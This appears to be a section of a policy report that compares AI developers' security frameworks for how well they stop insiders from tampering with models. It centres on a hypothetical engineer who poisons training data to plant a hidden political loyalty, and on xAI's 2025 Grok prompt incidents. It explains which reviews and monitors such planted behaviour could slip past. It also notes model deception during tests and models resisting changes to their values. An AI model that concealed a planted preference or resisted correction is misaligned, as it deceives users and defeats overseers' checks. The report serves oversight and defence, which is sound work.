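Amazon presents Appendix A as a summary of existing controls and says it has long protected its assets against external and internal threats. Most entries describe software engineering, data centres and cloud services in general. One entry near the end covers the systems Amazon uses to develop AI.

The most useful control against insiders is stated in a single clause: "Two-person rules govern all code check-ins". A check-in adds a change to a team's shared code. Because the rule applies to all code, it should cover training code, programs that select or filter data, and any grader that is an ordinary program. If the engineer rewrote such a grader to reward praise of her politician, a colleague would have to be involved before she could check in the change.

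However, she edits conversations, and Amazon doesn't say whether a change to a dataset counts as a check-in. If her team keeps its sample conversations in a code repository, the rule may well cover her edits. If the data is in separate storage, as large datasets usually are, it probably won't. It is also unclear whether the rule covers rewards that come from human ratings or a second model, since ratings are data and the second model's behaviour depends on its weights. Amazon mentions further two-person rules for "more sensitive operations" but doesn't name the operations. They could include replacing a dataset or starting a training run.

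Amazon also uses automated tools to check code changes for errors, and its deployment system lets staff reverse a software update that causes problems. In many cases it uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and it rejects changes to certain security-critical code if the proof fails. This works for encryption or access rules because engineers can specify exactly what the program should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for treating politicians fairly.

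Amazon also says that all software and AI projects must pass a security and safety review by a central team. This is valuable because it involves people from outside the engineer's group. But the team reviews projects, so a batch of data that she adds to an approved project might not trigger another review.

Separation of duties means that no one team controls everything. At Amazon, the people who run a data centre can't get into the software on its machines, and engineers have no privileged access to services that they neither build nor operate. This might stop the engineer from altering the deployed model's filters or the tests that the model must pass, if other teams run them. It doesn't stop her from editing her own team's data. Amazon divides access by service but doesn't say whether data preparation, training and evaluation count as separate services. If they do, Amazon has the division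 between stages that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

Amazon uses permission groups to control who can use what within a team. It updates them automatically as people change jobs and regularly audits the groups that control access to production systems. For AI development, engineers and data scientists must belong to the right group and log in with a hardware token before they "access or operate on any model systems or data". This is one of the few places where the appendix clearly refers to models, and "data" may well include training data. The control keeps out people who aren't in the group and would give investigators a shorter list of suspects, but it wouldn't stop an engineer whose job is to edit the data, because she would already belong to the right group.

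Amazon also runs background checks on staff where local law allows, watches for unusual access to sensitive resources, and has a security team follow up anything suspicious. Its examples of sensitive resources are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents, which suggests that Amazon is mainly worried about leaks. Access monitoring might catch an employee who suddenly opened hundreds of another team's documents, but it could miss an engineer who tampered with a dataset she opens every day, because only the content of her edit would be unusual.

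Amazon encrypts "model data and intermediate checkpoint results" with AES-256 GCM. Amazon presents this as data protection and doesn't mention that, besides keeping checkpoints secret, it gives them some protection against tampering while they are stored. If someone without the key alters an encrypted file, decryption fails. But encryption doesn't reveal changes to the model caused by the engineer's data, because the training job itself writes the new checkpoint and encrypts it correctly.

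The last control keeps people out of the machines that train the models, which use Nitro, custom hardware that Amazon designed to have no human operator access. Several other cloud services also run on hosts with "zero operator access", and elsewhere staff mostly use tools that carry out operations checked in advance. In an emergency, staff can still get direct access to some hosts, but Amazon logs what they do and sets alarms on sensitive actions. These measures improve training integrity by stopping a cloud administrator from quietly interfering with a training job. They do not limit what the model team, which includes the engineer, chooses to run.

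Amazon's wording clearly covers training code, one of the six points where an insider could change a model. It also covers graders when they are programs, and a system prompt if Amazon stores it with its code. Amazon encrypts checkpoints and restricts access to them, but it doesn't describe checking a deployed model against an approved fingerprint. For post-training data and late fine-tuning, Amazon describes who may have access, but it doesn't say that anyone else must approve what those people do.

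### Training data as a matter of safety

Amazon's control most likely to catch the engineer is the "rigorous data review process" in a different part of the framework, its Safety Measures. The review takes place at various stages of training and is intended to find and remove data that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Amazon also works with outside or internal domain experts to source the data for alignment training. Neither Meta nor Microsoft describes a comparable review in its first framework.

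Amazon presents this review as a way to make models safer, not as a defence against its own staff. To remove accidental hazards, the people who prepared the data can scan it once themselves. To guard against an insider, someone else has to review the data and repeat the review after any edit. Amazon doesn't say who reviews the data or whether it reviews later edits.

Such a review might also not recognise her edits as a problem, since friendly remarks about a politician may not look unsafe to a reviewer searching for instructions on making weapons. Amazon does test its models for fairness, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire for AI developers. Those tests might reveal a general political slant, but they would be much more likely to miss a preference that appears only in certain situations.

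In its list of Safety Measures, Amazon also says it trains its models to withstand "malicious customer fine-tuning" that could undo their alignment training. It therefore recognises that a short round of extra training can corrupt a model, but it mentions only customers as people who might do this. An employee who fine-tunes the model before release has better access than a customer and may face less suspicion.

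In the questionnaire, Amazon says that for a given model design, it has two main "control levers" over behaviour, the training data and the filters on requests and answers. The Security Measures in its framework explicitly include protection for the filters. For training data, the public text describes restricted access and a safety review, but it does not state the two-person rule explicitly, as it does for code.

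The same questionnaire included questions about how the company secures weights, algorithms and datasets, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Amazon answered these and several related questions with one general statement about its security, and referred readers to the framework and Appendix A. The appendix describes monitoring for insider threats, so Amazon presumably has such a programme. The reference to the framework and appendix adds no new information about datasets.

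In its plans for further security work, Amazon says its insider threat teams are helping to build better ways of tracking advanced attackers who try to get around the security of AI models. It wants to prevent any "side door" or "back door" access. Here "back door" means an unguarded way into the system, not the hidden behaviours that researchers call backdoors.

### Executives and the finished model

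All three companies test finished models for dangerous abilities, but none of their frameworks describes a search for hidden loyalties or a comparison between the released model and the approved one. Meta comes close in saying that its test environment should account for capabilities, such as deception, that could make results unreliable. A model that conceals a loyalty during tests is deceptive in that sense. But Meta's aim is to measure abilities accurately, and it doesn't propose looking for behaviour that someone planted.

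Microsoft mentions automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This could expose a hidden preference if the model wrote it down. But Microsoft lists it alongside abuse detection as a measure for monitoring deployed models, so any help in detecting tampering would be incidental and would come after release.

At each company, senior managers decide whether to release a model. At Meta, research and product staff and other reviewers first assess the remaining risk. The leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further mitigations. Meta presents the involvement of senior decision-makers throughout development as part of its oversight, but it provides no body that could overrule them and no way for employees to report suspected wrongdoing by them.

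Amazon sends any test result above a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer, and legal counsel. Senior leadership then decides whether to go ahead. Because the security officer and legal counsel are outside the development team, its head can't easily hide evidence of a dangerous ability. However, a secret loyalty in a model below the thresholds would never trigger a report.

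Microsoft's provisions are the strongest of the three on this point. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision and are responsible for checking that staff assessed the model in good faith. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns about the framework, or about AI governance more broadly, and can do so anonymously and with protection from retaliation. If an executive told an employee to ignore an odd dataset, the employee could use this channel. But it depends on someone noticing the dataset, and reports go only to the company, without the outside route that RAND recommends.

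### Open weights and later versions

Protecting model weights from theft matters less if the models will be released anyway. Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly, and its framework permits this for any model rated as moderate. Someone who steals such a model shortly before its release gains a little time and may get an earlier version without the final mitigations, so the weights are still worth protecting until release. But it is reasonable for Meta to let the level of protection depend on its release strategy.

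Open release also makes tampering harder to undo, though Meta could reply that openness helps people find problems. Meta says that releasing weights makes its models more transparent and lets the wider community assess them independently. This is an advantage over a closed model, since outsiders can examine the internals and run as many tests as they like. However, Meta lists weights, research papers and descriptions of its models as benefits of this openness, but not training data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, inspecting the data worked better than questioning the model.

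Meta and Microsoft have since revised their frameworks. Meta's version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks Meta tracks.

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, but through January 2026 its public documents still relied on the 2025 text. The questionnaire Amazon answered in October 2025 linked to the original document, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of company policies, showed no update for Amazon in December 2025. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested Nova 2.0 Lite under the framework Amazon had published for the Paris summit. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) had applied the same framework to an earlier model. None of these documents indicates a change in Amazon's security commitments.

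Amazon did change its approach to releasing models. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model with fully open weights for software engineering and other multi-step work. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, it is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed itself, and the licence lets users modify and redistribute it.

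Much of what Amazon writes about security doesn't apply to downloaded copies of Ergo, and Amazon's filters for hosted models don't protect them. Business Standard reports that Ergo has zero operator access on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, but that protects only the copies Amazon hosts. People who download Ergo depend on the controls Amazon applied while making it, including any checks it ran on the training data.

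## 2024 to 2025: frameworks from smaller and non-US developers

Five more developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and they differ over what needs protecting. Naver, a South Korean internet company, writes mainly about its users and services. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, aim to prevent theft of their weights and research secrets. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, treats the model as one part of the company network it has to defend. The chipmaker NVIDIA is a large company, but it says it has no frontier models in development, and its most relevant measures concern training data.

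Naver (2024) published first, on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit opened. G42 (2025) and Cohere (2025) announced their frameworks on 6 and 11 February 2025, in the same month as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. METR (2025) listed Magic's AGI Readiness Policy in March 2025. NVIDIA's document applies from August 2025.

The five questions get the following answers. Those for Magic and G42 follow the security wording that METR reproduces, together with G42's own summary.

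| Question | Naver | Magic | G42 | Cohere | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are insiders named? | No | By implication: "internal compartmentalization" | No: "malicious individual or organization" | Yes: "insider and external threats" | No, only "essential personnel" |
| Is modification named? | No | No: "extract", "steal" | No: "theft" | Yes: "modification", "data poisoning" | In part: "malicious content being embedded in the model" |
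| Is anything protected besides weights? | No security section | Training environments and code | Sensitive data, algorithmic secrets | Data, code and company systems | Datasets and fine-tuning |
| Are changes by authorised staff controlled? | No | No | Possibly, through multi-party access at level 3 | In part: code reviews, records of data | In part: records of data |
| Is there a check on the finished model or on executives? | Board committee | Some oversight, by METR's count | Governance board and audits | Comparison with earlier versions | Independent committee for the riskiest models |

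Cohere is the only one of the five developers to name both insiders and unauthorised modification, but its controls might not stop an insider from modifying a model.

### Services and their users

Naver's first framework covers loss of control, which it defines as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, which it defines as people using AI to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise turning a system against its original purpose. Naver reviews its most capable systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. For misuse, it considers a system's purpose and how much it needs guardrails, then decides whether to release it, restrict it to authorised users or withhold it.

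Naver's document does not address the security of the models themselves. It describes misuse as people "deliberately manipulating these systems to catastrophic effect", but its example is biochemical weapons, so "manipulating" seems to mean using a finished system to cause harm.

In July 2026 Naver replaced this document with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which focuses even less on the model itself. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* that the change extends Naver's safety management to services and the experience of using them. Naver now considers three groups (users, other members of society, and the AI service ecosystem) and three things to protect for each (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). The framework still does not mention weights, insiders, or tampering.

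Even so, the new method is better suited to tampering than a capability threshold in one respect, because Naver considers how widely people will use a service as well as how much harm it could do. A general service with a broad range of uses needs safety measures before launch, even if it can't help anyone build a weapon. This is a sensible way to decide where to look for planted preferences, since the damage they do grows with the number of users. Naver also tests whether a service "operates as intended", and a service with a planted preference does not, but the testers would need some reason to try the situations in which the preference appears.

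Naver also notes that its services increasingly combine its own models with models from other companies. An insider at a supplier could affect what Naver's users see, even if Naver guards its own training carefully. Naver says it will review the risks of combining models in a particular service, but it doesn't say it will ask suppliers how their models were trained or who could change them.

### Weights and research secrets

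Magic prioritizes preventing model theft because its other safeguards generally work only while it controls the models. It promises to harden its security against attempts to extract weights and "other resource-intensive outputs of our training process".

Magic's framework describes two measures, both based on RAND's report. Stronger protection for weights and code should make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states. Internal compartmentalisation, meaning strict limits on what each staff member can access, should prevent unauthorised access to "LLM training environments, code, and parameters". Including training environments as well as parameters (the weights) is useful because it also limits how many people could tamper with a training run.

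The compartments don't protect against an engineer who works inside one. They also come late, since Magic will introduce these measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication or possibly biological weapons. Magic's advertisement for a principal security engineer, copied on a recruitment site, similarly describes the main task as ensuring that weights and code "stay within the company", though it also mentions safeguarding training from unspecified threats.

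G42 has a more elaborate scheme, with four Security Mitigation Levels. It assigns a model to a level according to its dangerous capabilities, initially in biology and offensive hacking. METR reproduces the definitions, and G42 lists some of the measures on its website:

1. Level 1 is for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. They need no new security measures, and G42 may release them as open source.
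2. Level 2 is for models that need controlled access. It should be highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation could get the weights or sensitive data. G42 includes state-sponsored groups, organised criminals and terrorists here, and the measures include access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks.
3. Level 3 is for models approaching capabilities that could help state programmes. Security should withstand concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. G42 adds encryption, multi-party access controls and a zero-trust architecture, in which the network checks every request, even from a device inside it.
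4. Level 4 is the maximum. Security should withstand concerted attempts, with state support, to steal the weights.

These steps are less distinct than RAND's. State-sponsored attackers already appear at level 2, and the tests for levels 3 and 4 are almost identical. Level 3 covers algorithmic secrets that the definition of level 4 leaves out, presumably because G42 assumes that level 4 includes them. The top two levels must therefore differ in their security measures, but G42's summary describes level 4 only as "maximum security measures".

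The tests at levels 2 to 4 all concern what an attacker could obtain. G42 says the levels protect against theft of weights, loss of sensitive data, and model inversion, in which someone uses a model's answers to infer information about its training data. An attacker who changed the weights without taking them would not cause G42 to fail any of these tests.

G42's multi-party access controls could still hinder him. If two people must approve any access to the weights, including permission to overwrite them, nobody can replace a checkpoint alone. The engineer who edits conversations doesn't need access to the weights, however, and her model would probably not reach level 3. If it had only minimal hazardous capabilities, G42 would place it at level 1, which requires no extra security, and might publish the altered weights.

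### Data, code and company systems

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) starts from what the company's business customers need. It describes its task as protecting models and their surroundings from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". This covers integrity and availability (keeping systems working) as well as confidentiality.

Cohere applies layered controls to model development and its general operations year-round, whatever the model can do, while Meta and G42 tighten security as a model becomes more dangerous. Cohere's approach is the better starting point for addressing tampering, because a bank that uses a model to search its internal documents needs to trust it even if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

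Cohere also argues against capability thresholds, on the grounds that research on whether models will acquire catastrophic abilities, and whether these would lead to real harm, is still limited in method and transparency. It says studies of biological risk, for instance, look at access to information but not at the other steps needed to cause harm, and don't systematically compare models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

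That is a fair complaint about the evidence available in early 2025, but waiting for measurable harm is risky, because weights stolen today can't be recovered if later research shows them to be dangerous. The rule also covers integrity threats unevenly. Data poisoning counts as a known risk, partly because Cohere draws on established catalogues of vulnerabilities from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and MITRE, an American research organisation. But Cohere's method has no obvious place for secret loyalties, because nobody has observed one in a commercial model.

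Cohere lists data poisoning as a key risk at two stages: when it acquires and prepares data, and when it trains and tests a model. Its measures for the first stage include:

- records of each dataset's source, processing steps, storage location and access permissions
- controls on outside suppliers, such as data vendors and companies that label data
- just-in-time access, which gives people permission only for as long as they need it

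The supplier controls are plainly aimed at outside companies. The other two would also constrain employees, but Cohere never describes an employee as the person doing the poisoning. It describes the harm as "malicious actors" exploiting a poisoned model, for example to expose sensitive information. Cohere lists insider threats elsewhere, among dangers that "could expose our models, systems, or sensitive data", and doesn't connect them to data poisoning.

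If the records capture every processing step, the engineer's batch of conversations should still appear in the dataset's history, and an investigator could trace it to her. A colleague who happened to check the history before training might ask where the batch came from. But Cohere doesn't say that anyone has to check, or that a second person has to approve the change. Just-in-time access wouldn't help much either, because editing the data is her job.

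Code is a little better protected. Cohere lists code reviews among its product development controls, along with automated security scans, penetration testing and bug bounties. Like Amazon's two-person rule, the reviews could extend to training code and some graders. The other controls suggest that Cohere is mainly looking for mistakes an outsider could exploit. An honest reviewer might still catch sabotage, but reviewers looking for accidental bugs read code differently than they would if they suspected its author.

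Cohere's account is weakest on the last stage, when it improves and fine-tunes models after release. The risks listed for this stage don't include data poisoning, but Souly and colleagues, and Lamerton and Roger, planted hidden behaviours in existing models through fine-tuning. Cohere also uses feedback from users at this stage, which could give outsiders a way to tamper with the model. Some of its earlier data controls may also apply to fine-tuning, but its public table doesn't show this.

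NVIDIA's measures are harder to assess because they would apply to models it isn't making. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. If NVIDIA's pre-deployment tests found capabilities at that level, the company would "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and apply rigorous but unspecified security protocols. It would also restrict fine-tuning without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, to stop people from retraining a model on dangerous tasks or making it refuse less often.

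This is one of the few places where a developer treats late fine-tuning as something to control. NVIDIA probably has customers in mind, since it sells the tool to businesses for adapting models to their own needs. The restriction could also cover staff who use the tool, but an engineer with access to the weights could train the model with other software. Even a strict filter might let her conversations through, since they contain no weapons research and don't change the model's refusals.

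NVIDIA's data tool, NeMo Curator, is more relevant to insider tampering. Simkin and colleagues say that it reduces the risk of "malicious content being embedded in the model" by letting only vetted data into training. It records each dataset's origin, transformations and filters so that an auditor can check the "data supply chain". That phrase suggests more concern about bad sources or suppliers than about insiders. An edit made within the tool should leave a trace, whoever made it, but text that an engineer wrote beforehand would carry whatever description of its origin she supplied. NVIDIA also describes what the tool can do without requiring its own teams to use it on every dataset.

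### Scoring a planted behaviour

NVIDIA's framework also has a formula for comparing risks, which can be applied to the engineer's model. The formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Likelihood runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Severity is the sum of two scores, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it begins. Observability is the sum of two more, for how hard the hazard is to detect and how unpredictably it occurs. Each of these four scores runs from 0.5 to 2, so the product lies between 1 and 64.

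Suppose a team considers a planted loyalty very unlikely (1), and thinks the harm would be permanent (2) and immediate once the model is in service (2). The fault is latent (2), but it appears only in particular situations, which NVIDIA would call localised (0.5). The score is 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 0.5), or 10 out of 64. In NVIDIA's own example, a model that users prompt to spread disinformation scores 49 before controls and 5 afterwards.

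The formula rightly gives extra weight to faults that are hard to find. But changing the likelihood from very low to high raises the loyalty's score from 10 to 40, and there is almost no public data on how often employees sabotage models. A team that has never caught anyone will tend to choose the lowest number, even though it would also have caught no one if the tampering had worked.

NVIDIA's list of frontier hazards includes influence operations and the erosion of democratic values through AI-generated content. A model that quietly promotes a politician could cause that harm. But in the disinformation example, the hazard comes from an adversarial prompt, and the controls are blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output. These controls would do little when an ordinary user's innocent question triggers the planted answer.

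### Who approves the finished model

Cohere has an unusually definite release rule, under which a model is ready if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with earlier released versions. Cohere tests for bias, so a crude political slant might show up as a regression, but a narrow one probably wouldn't, just as Souly and colleagues' hidden triggers barely affected standard test scores. If the engineer had already altered the previous version, Cohere would be comparing one tampered model with another.

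Cohere's modelling organisation both builds the models and runs the final evaluation. The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Outside specialists test the security of significant releases, but they look for ways to break into the software containers in which Cohere delivers its models. Customers can also run their own tests. Those who run a model privately have good reason to, because Cohere can't see their data and may never learn that the model is behaving strangely.

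In October 2025 Cohere announced a commitment to model signing, which is not part of its framework. The developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model so that customers can check that nobody has altered or replaced the file since it was signed. The signature can't show whether the model was trained on bad data.

NVIDIA separates approval from development more clearly, at least for its riskiest models. It gives every model a risk score from 1 to 5 based on its purpose, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model gets a 5 and needs a detailed assessment approved by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. At level 4 the head of the business unit approves the assessment, and at lower levels engineering teams mostly document their own results. NVIDIA can move a model from 5 to 4 by technically restricting it to a well-defined use, which shifts approval from the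 committee to the business unit head. The restriction reduces many risks but doesn't make the training data more trustworthy.

NVIDIA also repeats a risk assessment when someone significantly modifies a component. This could work as change control if a training set counts as a component and someone defines "significantly". A few thousand conversations added to a large dataset might look insignificant by volume, and the team of the engineer who added them could make that judgement.

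G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and investigates breaches, and the company promises independent audits. Naver's board has the final say on AI safety, as it did in 2024. In March 2026, Naver also set up an AI Safety Center outside its service teams, under the executive responsible for corporate responsibility. These bodies give employees somewhere to report suspicions and make it harder for one executive to get a model approved alone. But they depend on what the development team tells them unless an auditor inspects the data directly.

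### Revisions and missing frameworks

Naver's 2026 revision is the only known new version among these five. G42's website still summarised its 2025 framework in February 2026. In March 2026, Cohere's web page *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* still described the company's framework as "the first published version".

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are missing from METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks: 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. By then, all but the two late signatories, MiniMax and 01.ai, were ten months past the deadline. Any of the eight may have published safety or security policies that METR did not count as a framework, but outsiders have no framework from these companies to assess against the five questions.

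None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai, has published a framework. China's best-known framework comes from two organisations that did not sign the Seoul commitments: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. They published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025, and the laboratory soon applied it to existing models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models tested belonged in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, where developers should strengthen their safeguards. The laboratory can test other developers' models, but only those developers can set rules about who may edit their training data.

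## 2025: unauthorised changes to Grok and xAI's first framework

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok, signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework in February 2025, the month of the deadline, but only as a draft. It did not finish the document until August. In the meantime Grok's behaviour changed abruptly three times, in full public view, after someone at xAI had changed its instructions or the code around them. The company therefore wrote its first finished framework with fresh experience of how its own staff could alter a model's behaviour.

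### The drafts of February 2025

The draft of 10 February covered only "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, released about a week later. It dealt with malicious use and loss of control. In its only sentence on security, xAI said it intended to adopt standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor".

xAI's promise to stop motivated non-state actors from stealing Grok's weights leaves out thieves who work for a state, so it is roughly as ambitious as RAND's SL3, though xAI doesn't mention RAND's levels. Read literally, the promise covers an employee who copies the weights, but not someone who alters Grok without stealing it.

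The draft discusses modification only among its tests for loss of control. xAI considered measuring whether its models cared about "protecting their values from being modified", since a model that resists correction is harder to control. The test is sensible, but a model that accepts correction will accept it from anyone who can reach its training or its prompt, so it matters more who has that access than it would for a model that resists.

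In a second version, dated 20 February, xAI kept the security sentence word for word but added an exception that let Grok answer dangerous requests when the information was already easy to find. In both versions, xAI promised an update within three months and said employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously. Neither version listed the system prompt among its example safeguards, which were training Grok to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt the internal patterns behind hazardous output.

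### February: an instruction to ignore sources

By 23 February, three days after the second draft, users had noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was part of the chatbot's search instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), so it affected which sources Grok used as well as what it answered.

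Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". Nolan calls the block brief, and Babuschkin said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, but it is unclear how long the line was live.

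He also said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open for users to read. He has a point, since the same line might have lasted much longer at a company that hid its prompts. But users found it only after it had gone live. One person could apparently change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone else's approval. A two-person rule would have stopped this employee whether or not he had absorbed the culture. In his posts, as Nolan reports them, Babuschkin does not promise a new control.

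### May: a political answer to unrelated questions

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X, Musk's social network. Users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as why business software is hard to replace, got comments on "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the episode lasted several hours. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI then restored the earlier prompt.

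VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. It already had a review process for prompt changes, it said, and someone had circumvented it. It then made three promises:

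- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems miss.

Only the second promise would stop a bad edit before it reached users. It is also the one outsiders can't verify, because xAI did not say how its existing review had failed. Engineers may have been allowed to skip review in an emergency, or the software may never have enforced it, and those are different problems. VentureBeat noted that xAI had given no names or technical detail, and that the motive was unclear.

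A writer for *Rolling Stone* asked Grok whether Musk was responsible, and it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply isn't evidence, because a chatbot doesn't know who edited its prompt, but it does point to a problem with the word "unauthorised". If the chief executive can approve any change, the same edit made on his orders would have broken no rule, and a review by his own employees might not have stopped it.

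Soon afterwards Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI blamed the same modification, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. It isn't obvious how an instruction about South Africa would make Grok doubt this, and outsiders could not judge whether one change explained both answers without the exact wording of the edit.

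In July, after a worse Grok scandal than the one in May, sixteen US senators and representatives from both parties asked xAI which checks it had put in place since May. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), requested answers by 11 August.

### July: an update that revived old instructions

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company itself edited Grok's prompt and published the changes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports another instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

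On 8 July the bot on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's home and assault him. According to the lawmakers' letter, it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than a hundred times in an hour. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said that night it was removing posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. At the weekend xAI issued a longer apology, in which it said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours, according to Hadas Gold's CNN report *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

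xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, gave the fullest account in an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that an "unintended update" to code upstream of the bot had "inadvertently activated deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending people and to mirror the tone of the user it was answering, even when that user was an extremist. Lim called it "a bug, plain and simple".

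On this account, the July episode was a software change that went wrong, whereas nobody had approved the changes in February and May. xAI had promised in May to review changes to the prompt, but a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt file would have missed the July problem, because the harmful text was already in the system and a change to other code activated it. Catching the problem would have required checking the complete instructions that the model receives after all the code has run.

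Lim also wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Either xAI did not run them on this update, or they did not cover the effects of the revived instructions. She said the company had since deleted the instructions, added tests before release and published data about the bot.

xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, but the public collection was incomplete as well. One of the lines that xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the collection by hand, and he recommended automatically updating it whenever a new prompt went live. The missing line may have come from old instructions that predated xAI's publication of its prompts. People who read the public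 prompts in early July could see the "politically incorrect" line but not the one xAI later blamed, and they could not tell how much each had contributed.

A week later xAI reported two more faults, in its new model Grok 4. The model searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that it had also been aligning itself with Musk's views on some questions. xAI didn't describe either fault as an unauthorised change. The second fault shows how hard it would be to diagnose a secret loyalty from behaviour alone, since a model may favour its company's owner because someone planted the preference or because of an accident in how it searches for answers.

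### What the incidents are evidence of

All three main episodes concern instructions that Grok read when it answered, and none of xAI's explanations involves Grok's training. Lim denied that the July episode involved any change to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". This is the company's own account, but the quick recoveries are consistent with it. xAI ended each episode by restoring or deleting instructions, which would not have removed a tendency trained into the weights.

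The February and May incidents are good evidence that xAI's change control failed, but not that anyone compromised its training, or even that its controls on training data are weak. Companies adjust prompts often and in a hurry, and xAI may guard its datasets more carefully than its prompts. The incidents are still a reason to ask how well it guards those datasets, because a prompt change is about the easiest kind of change to review, and by xAI's account one got past an existing review.

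These changes were also unusually easy to notice. In February users could read the offending line in the prompt. In May Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about software, and in July it praised Hitler on a public network. If an engineer edited the post-training data instead, there would be no such line for users to read, and the model might behave oddly only in a few situations. Prompt changes can also be harder to notice than these were. If the May edit had applied only to people who asked about South Africa, it might have lasted for weeks.

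For the same reason, the lack of similar scandals at other developers is weak evidence about their controls. Clumsy changes get caught, and the February change came to light partly because xAI let people see its prompts.

### The framework of August 2025

xAI (2025) dated its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August, about three months later than promised, and has revised it twice since, in December 2025 and June 2026. The five questions get these answers for the drafts and the first finished version:

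| Question | Drafts, February 2025 | Framework, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Are insiders named? | No | No |
| Is modification named? | Only in tests of whether a model resists changes to its values | Only as attacks by users, such as jailbreaks |
| Is anything protected besides weights? | "Grok" as a whole, against theft | "Critical model information" and reasoning traces, against copying |
| Are changes by authorised staff controlled? | No | No |
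| Is there a check on the finished model or on executives? | Tests of honesty and values, anonymous reporting | Tests of honesty and flattery, anonymous reporting |

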